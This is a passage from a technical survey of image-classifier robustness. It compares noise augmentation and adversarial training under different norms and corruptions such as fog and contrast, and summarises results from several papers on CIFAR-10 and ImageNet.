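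The noise-trained networks in *PRBench* were also tested on noise up to four times as strong as their training noise. Under uniform noise of up to 0.12, which has a standard deviation of 0.069 per coordinate, accuracy on all test images is about 66% for training on weak uniform noise and about 80% for adversarial training. Ford and colleagues' Wide ResNet, trained and tested at σ = 0.075, reached 90.4%. This network is larger, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that someone who knows how strong the noise will be should still train on noise of that strength.

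Adversarial training also overfits more than noise training. In *PRBench*, the PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack was 25 percentage points higher on training images than on test images. Its gap in robustness to weak uniform noise was 11 points, compared with 5 for the noise-trained network. Zhang and colleagues partly explain this with an upper bound on the gap, which has an extra term for adversarial training because the adversarial loss is less smooth as a function of the weights. Averaging the loss over random perturbations avoids this term.

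### Guarantees that neither method provides

Neither low loss on noisy copies nor resistance to known attacks shows how many inputs lie close to the boundary. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) study the boundary volume, which is the probability that a random input lies within distance r of the boundary. They look for accurate classifiers whose boundary volume is at most a constant times Kr, where K describes how much boundary the best comparable classifiers have.

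Adversarial training does not guarantee a small boundary volume, because attacks not used in training may still succeed. Smoothing removes small regions of wrong answers, but it can also remove correct detail when the boundary is more complicated than a single plane. Lange and colleagues give the example of a class that fills a thin band between two parallel planes r/100 apart. Noise on the scale of r nearly always moves a point out of the band, so a correction based on noisy neighbours gives every input the same label.

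An alternative algorithm replaces the attack with a mathematical constraint. It fits a polynomial in x and one extra input, a. When a is positive, the polynomial represents the highest score within distance a of x, and when a is negative, it represents the lowest score within distance |a|. A ball of radius a around a slightly shifted point lies inside a slightly larger ball around x, so the polynomial should change no faster when x moves than when a grows. Enforcing this condition gives usable bounds on how much the score can change within distance r, without searching for the worst perturbation.

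The proof assumes that the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which photographs do not. The running time is also far too long for images. With K = 1 and small r, the time needed to come within 10 percentage points of the best possible error grows roughly like n¹⁰⁰, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent.

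## Other norms and other corruptions

The half-space prediction assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction and that we measure the adversary's perturbation by its L2 length. Rounding, compression and weather disturb images in other ways, and many attacks limit the change to each pixel value instead of the total length. For a flat boundary, we can still calculate how random and worst-case perturbations are related, but the relation then depends on the boundary's orientation.

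### Noise that favours some directions

Let w be the normal of a flat boundary and Σ the covariance matrix of the noise, which records how strongly the pixel values vary and how far they vary together. As noted earlier, the standard deviation of the noise along the normal, which is ‖√Σw‖/‖w‖, takes the place of σ in the half-space prediction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* scales Σ to have trace 1, so that the root-mean-square length of the noise is 1. At a fixed error rate, random noise is then longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor of order

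‖w‖ / ‖√Σw‖.

If the noise is equally strong in all directions, this factor is √n, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. If the noise is confined to 30 of the 3,072 directions, equally strong in each, and w lies in their span, the factor falls to √30, or about 5.5. An error rate of 1% under noise of length 5.54 would then put the boundary 2.4 from the image instead of 0.23.

If w is perpendicular to all 30 directions, the noise never causes an error, however close the boundary is. If w points in a random direction, about 30/3,072 of its squared length lies along the noisy directions, and the factor is again about 55.

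Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi tested the random-direction case on VGG-19, using 30,000 ImageNet images and noise that affected only nearly white pixels. At an error rate of 15%, their bounds place the factor between ½√n and 2√n. The measured factors roughly agreed, but some images with many white pixels tolerated more noise. White pixels often belong to the background, so the noise directions were probably not random relative to the boundary.

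An MNIST experiment by Ford and colleagues is harder to explain. They drew Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 and kept only the part along the 100 directions in which the digits vary most. An ordinary network's error rate was 36.7% under this noise, compared with 3.1% under the full noise. Removing part of the noise cannot increase its standard deviation along any direction, so with a single flat boundary the error rate could not rise. With nine flat boundaries it could rise at most ninefold, to about 28%, which is still below the measured rate. Either the boundary curves strongly at this scale, or the two kinds of noise had different strengths despite the same nominal σ.

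### From L2 to L∞

The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value. An adversary limited to an L∞ norm of ε can change every pixel value by ε in the harmful direction. This shifts a linear classifier's score w·x by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Noise drawn uniformly between −a and a for each pixel value shifts the score by only about a‖w‖₂/√3, because most of the contributions cancel.

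The adversary's advantage therefore depends on ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This ratio is √n if all weights have the same size and 1 if the classifier uses a single pixel value. For a random normal vector in high dimension, it is about 0.80√n. At an error rate of 1%, uniform noise on a CIFAR-10 image would then have an amplitude 33 times the smallest L∞ perturbation.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi prove a general version for noise drawn uniformly from an Lp ball, where the Lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes. The factor is of order

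n^(1/p)·‖w‖_q / ‖w‖₂, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For a random normal, this grows like √n for every p above 1. At p = 1, where the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, it grows slightly faster, like √(2n ln n). The estimate based on random normals was also accurate for VGG-19 across the tested values of p.

The error rate under Gaussian noise constrains L∞ distance less tightly than L2 distance. With noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of μ = 1%, a flat boundary lies at an L2 distance of 0.23, but for a CIFAR-10 image its L∞ distance can be anywhere from 0.0042 to 0.23, depending on the boundary's orientation. If the boundary's normal vector points in a random direction, the L∞ distance is about 0.0053, or 1.3 steps on the 256-step brightness scale.

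Rounding pixel values to fewer levels is a practical example of L∞ noise. If the levels are Δ apart, the rounding error behaves roughly like uniform noise between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. For a 224 × 224 image, Δ can be about 315 times the smallest L∞ perturbation, according to the estimate. The network should therefore tolerate rounding to 8 levels even if an adversary can change the label by shifting each pixel value by only a tenth of a brightness step. In a test on 8,000 ImageNet images, the prediction was close to the number of levels VGG-19 needed, and most images kept their label with 8 levels.

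The same √n makes Gaussian smoothing weak against L∞ perturbations. A change of ε in every coordinate has an L2 length of ε√n, so a certified L2 radius R covers L∞ perturbations only up to R/√n. We cannot certify a larger L∞ radius from the vote shares alone, because the base classifier might have a flat boundary whose normal has entries of equal size. To cover changes of 8 brightness steps in a 224 × 224 image, R must be 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, this requires a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range of pixel values.

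### The MNIST exception

Making a network more robust in one norm can make it less robust to noise. The adversarially trained MNIST network that did worse than an ordinary one under Gaussian noise had been trained against L∞ attacks. Ford and colleagues found an even larger gap under pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black. With a fifth of the pixels affected, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network.

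The pixel thresholding described earlier accounts for both gaps. If the network uses only whether each pixel is above 0.5, an adversary who can change each pixel of a purely black-and-white digit by up to 0.49 cannot affect its output, even though the perturbation can have an L2 length of 13.7. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 has a length of only 8.4, but it pushes some pixels across the threshold. Pepper noise turns white pixels black, so no threshold can cancel it.

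This network's decision boundary would consist of flat pieces perpendicular to the pixel axes that meet at many corners. It would not resemble a half-space at the scale of the noise. An L2 adversary could flip any nine pixels with a perturbation of length 1.5.

The adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one on some tests, but it did better under random spatial distortions, which shift pixels slightly. Its accuracy under these distortions was 93.2%, compared with 89.5% for the ordinary network.

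### Fog and contrast

Hendrycks and Dietterich created the benchmarks CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C to test networks under 15 common corruptions, including noise, blur, weather effects and compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity. The table gives the accuracy of Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. The averages leave out Gaussian noise, and each σ is the upper limit of the range used in training.

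| CIFAR-10-C test | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Gaussian, σ up to 0.1 | Gaussian, σ up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 84.6% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | 89.0% | 81.2% |
| Fog, all severities | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% | 51.8% |
| Contrast, all severities | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Severest fog | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
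| Severest contrast | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% | 18.0% |

Adversarial training and moderate Gaussian augmentation improve average accuracy across corruptions, but they make the network much less accurate on fog and low contrast. Under the most severe contrast change, the accuracy of the noise-trained networks is not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

These losses are consistent with the half-space relation, which covers additive random noise. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel value towards the image's average brightness, so a given image always moves along the same line. Reducing the contrast to a tenth moves a CIFAR-10 image by 12.5 if its pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 moves it by only about 0.1 along that line. The noise error rate and the distance to the nearest error therefore hardly depend on how the network classifies images so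 far along the line. Fog combines a similar loss of contrast with a smooth haze.

Even the gains on noise can depend on its exact form. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network, trained with σ up to 0.4, on the benchmark's most severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise directly, but 10% on the benchmark's published files, which store the noisy images as JPEGs. A person can hardly see the difference between the two versions of the images. Noise training raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6% on the corruptions they could apply directly, but only from 38.8% to 42.7% on the published files. The two averages are not fully comparable, because the published files include some corruptions they could not apply themselves.

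Whether adversarial training appears to improve robustness to corruptions also depends on how one averages the results. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, report that it raised average CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 77% to 81%. They also divided the adversarially trained network's error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's and averaged the ratios. By this measure, the adversarially trained network did worse, scoring 108 to the ordinary network's 100. For example, adversarial training raised the error rate under brightness changes from only 5% to 13%, a ratio of 2.6.

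### Coarse and fine patterns

Yin and colleagues explain much of the trade-off by splitting images into wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes across the image and high frequencies to fine detail. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Blurring mainly removes high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect low ones. Yin and colleagues propose that noise training and adversarial training both make a network rely less on fine detail and more on coarse patterns.

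To test this, they added noise with an L2 length of 8, limited to a range of frequencies, to CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, but it did far worse than they did when the noise contained only high frequencies.

They also put a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network trained without noise. The network's accuracy rose from 68% to 74% on shot noise and from 57% to 88% on glass blur, but fell from 90% to 82% on fog and from 82% to 69% on contrast. Reducing the use of fine detail is therefore enough to produce a similar trade-off.

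The formula for unequal noise shows how this is compatible with a greater distance to the boundary. The lowest-frequency noise in their test occupies 27 of the 3,072 directions, close to the 30 in the earlier example. Suppose a flat boundary is 0.23 from an image, and 27/3,072 of its normal's squared length lies in those 27 directions. Noise of length 8 then causes about 5% errors, whether it is equal in all directions or confined to the 27. If training then doubles the distance but turns the normal so that a quarter of its squared length lies in the low-frequency directions, the error rate falls to 0.06% under equal noise but rises to 27% under low-frequency noise.

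Adversarial perturbations offer some evidence for such a turn. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations spread across all frequencies for an ordinary network but concentrated at low frequencies for an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network was also sensitive to added patterns at almost every frequency, which helps explain why removing high frequencies, for example with JPEG compression, is a poor defence.

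Frequency does not fully explain the effect of fog, however. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. Its accuracy on the most severe fog was 46%, compared with 74% for an ordinary network, even though it had become more robust to low-frequency noise. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not coarse patterns, because coarse patterns contain most of the information in a photograph. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes robustness to low-frequency corruptions as harder to achieve.

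The trade-off can be avoided. Yin and colleagues tested a network trained with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations, after removing the contrast and brightness transformations from the mixture. The network still had 95% accuracy on both fog and contrast. Its accuracy under shot noise was 78%, above the ordinary network's 68% but well below the noise-trained network's 92%.

### Tuning the noise and the attack

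Later comparisons show that the strength of training matters as much as the method. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise on half of the images in each batch. With σ = 0.5, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Excluding the benchmark's noise corruptions, accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 29.1% on the full benchmark.

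Rusak and colleagues also measured accuracy under attacks with an L2 length of at most 0.12. Noise training raised this accuracy from 41.1% to 49.0%, and the adversarially trained network reached 58.1%. Yet the adversarially trained network had the lowest accuracy on corruptions, probably in part because its accuracy on clean images was only 60.5%, compared with about 75% for the other two.

In another experiment, they trained a generator to find the most harmful noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. The median length needed to change the ordinary network's answer was 16.2 for this noise, compared with 39.0 for Gaussian noise. Noise whose coordinates are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, should act on a flat boundary much like Gaussian noise. The generator may have shifted the mean or correlated the three colour values of a pixel. If it did neither, the large difference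 would be evidence that the boundary is not flat over such distances.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, argue that earlier comparisons used adversarial training with perturbations that were too large. On CIFAR-10-C, training with the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 gave 73.8% accuracy, slightly below ordinary training, while a limit of 1/255 gave 82.7%. The table shows their results with tuned settings for each method. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

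| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Gaussian noise on all images | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

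Gaussian augmentation has an advantage in this comparison because the benchmark includes Gaussian noise and similar corruptions. L2 adversarial training improved CIFAR-10 accuracy in all four groups of corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), whereas Gaussian augmentation reduced accuracy on weather and digital effects. On fog and contrast, every method did worse than ordinary training. On ImageNet-100, adversarial training improved overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

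Kireev and colleagues attribute the weakness of training with noise on every image to the thin shell in which the noisy copies lie. With one fixed σ, almost no training examples fall closer to the original image, so training doesn't ensure a low loss there. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss at almost exactly that noise level and a higher loss under weaker noise. Leaving half of the images clean largely solved this problem on CIFAR-10, but only partly on ImageNet-100. Ford and colleagues chose σ at random, which falls somewhere between noising every image at a fixed σ and leaving half clean, so their results probably understate what well-tuned noise training can achieve.

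Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 worked best with an L2 limit of only 0.1, although the corruptions are more than ten times as long. This is unsurprising for corruptions that resemble random noise, because under the half-space relation a small increase in the distance to a flat boundary protects against much longer random perturbations. Varied transformations did even better. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) highlights AugMix, which combines several chains of image transformations. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, the full version of AugMix reached 88.6% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 59.3% on corrupted ImageNet-100 images. Adding adversarial perturbations to the network's internal layers during training raised these to 89.6% and 61.1%.
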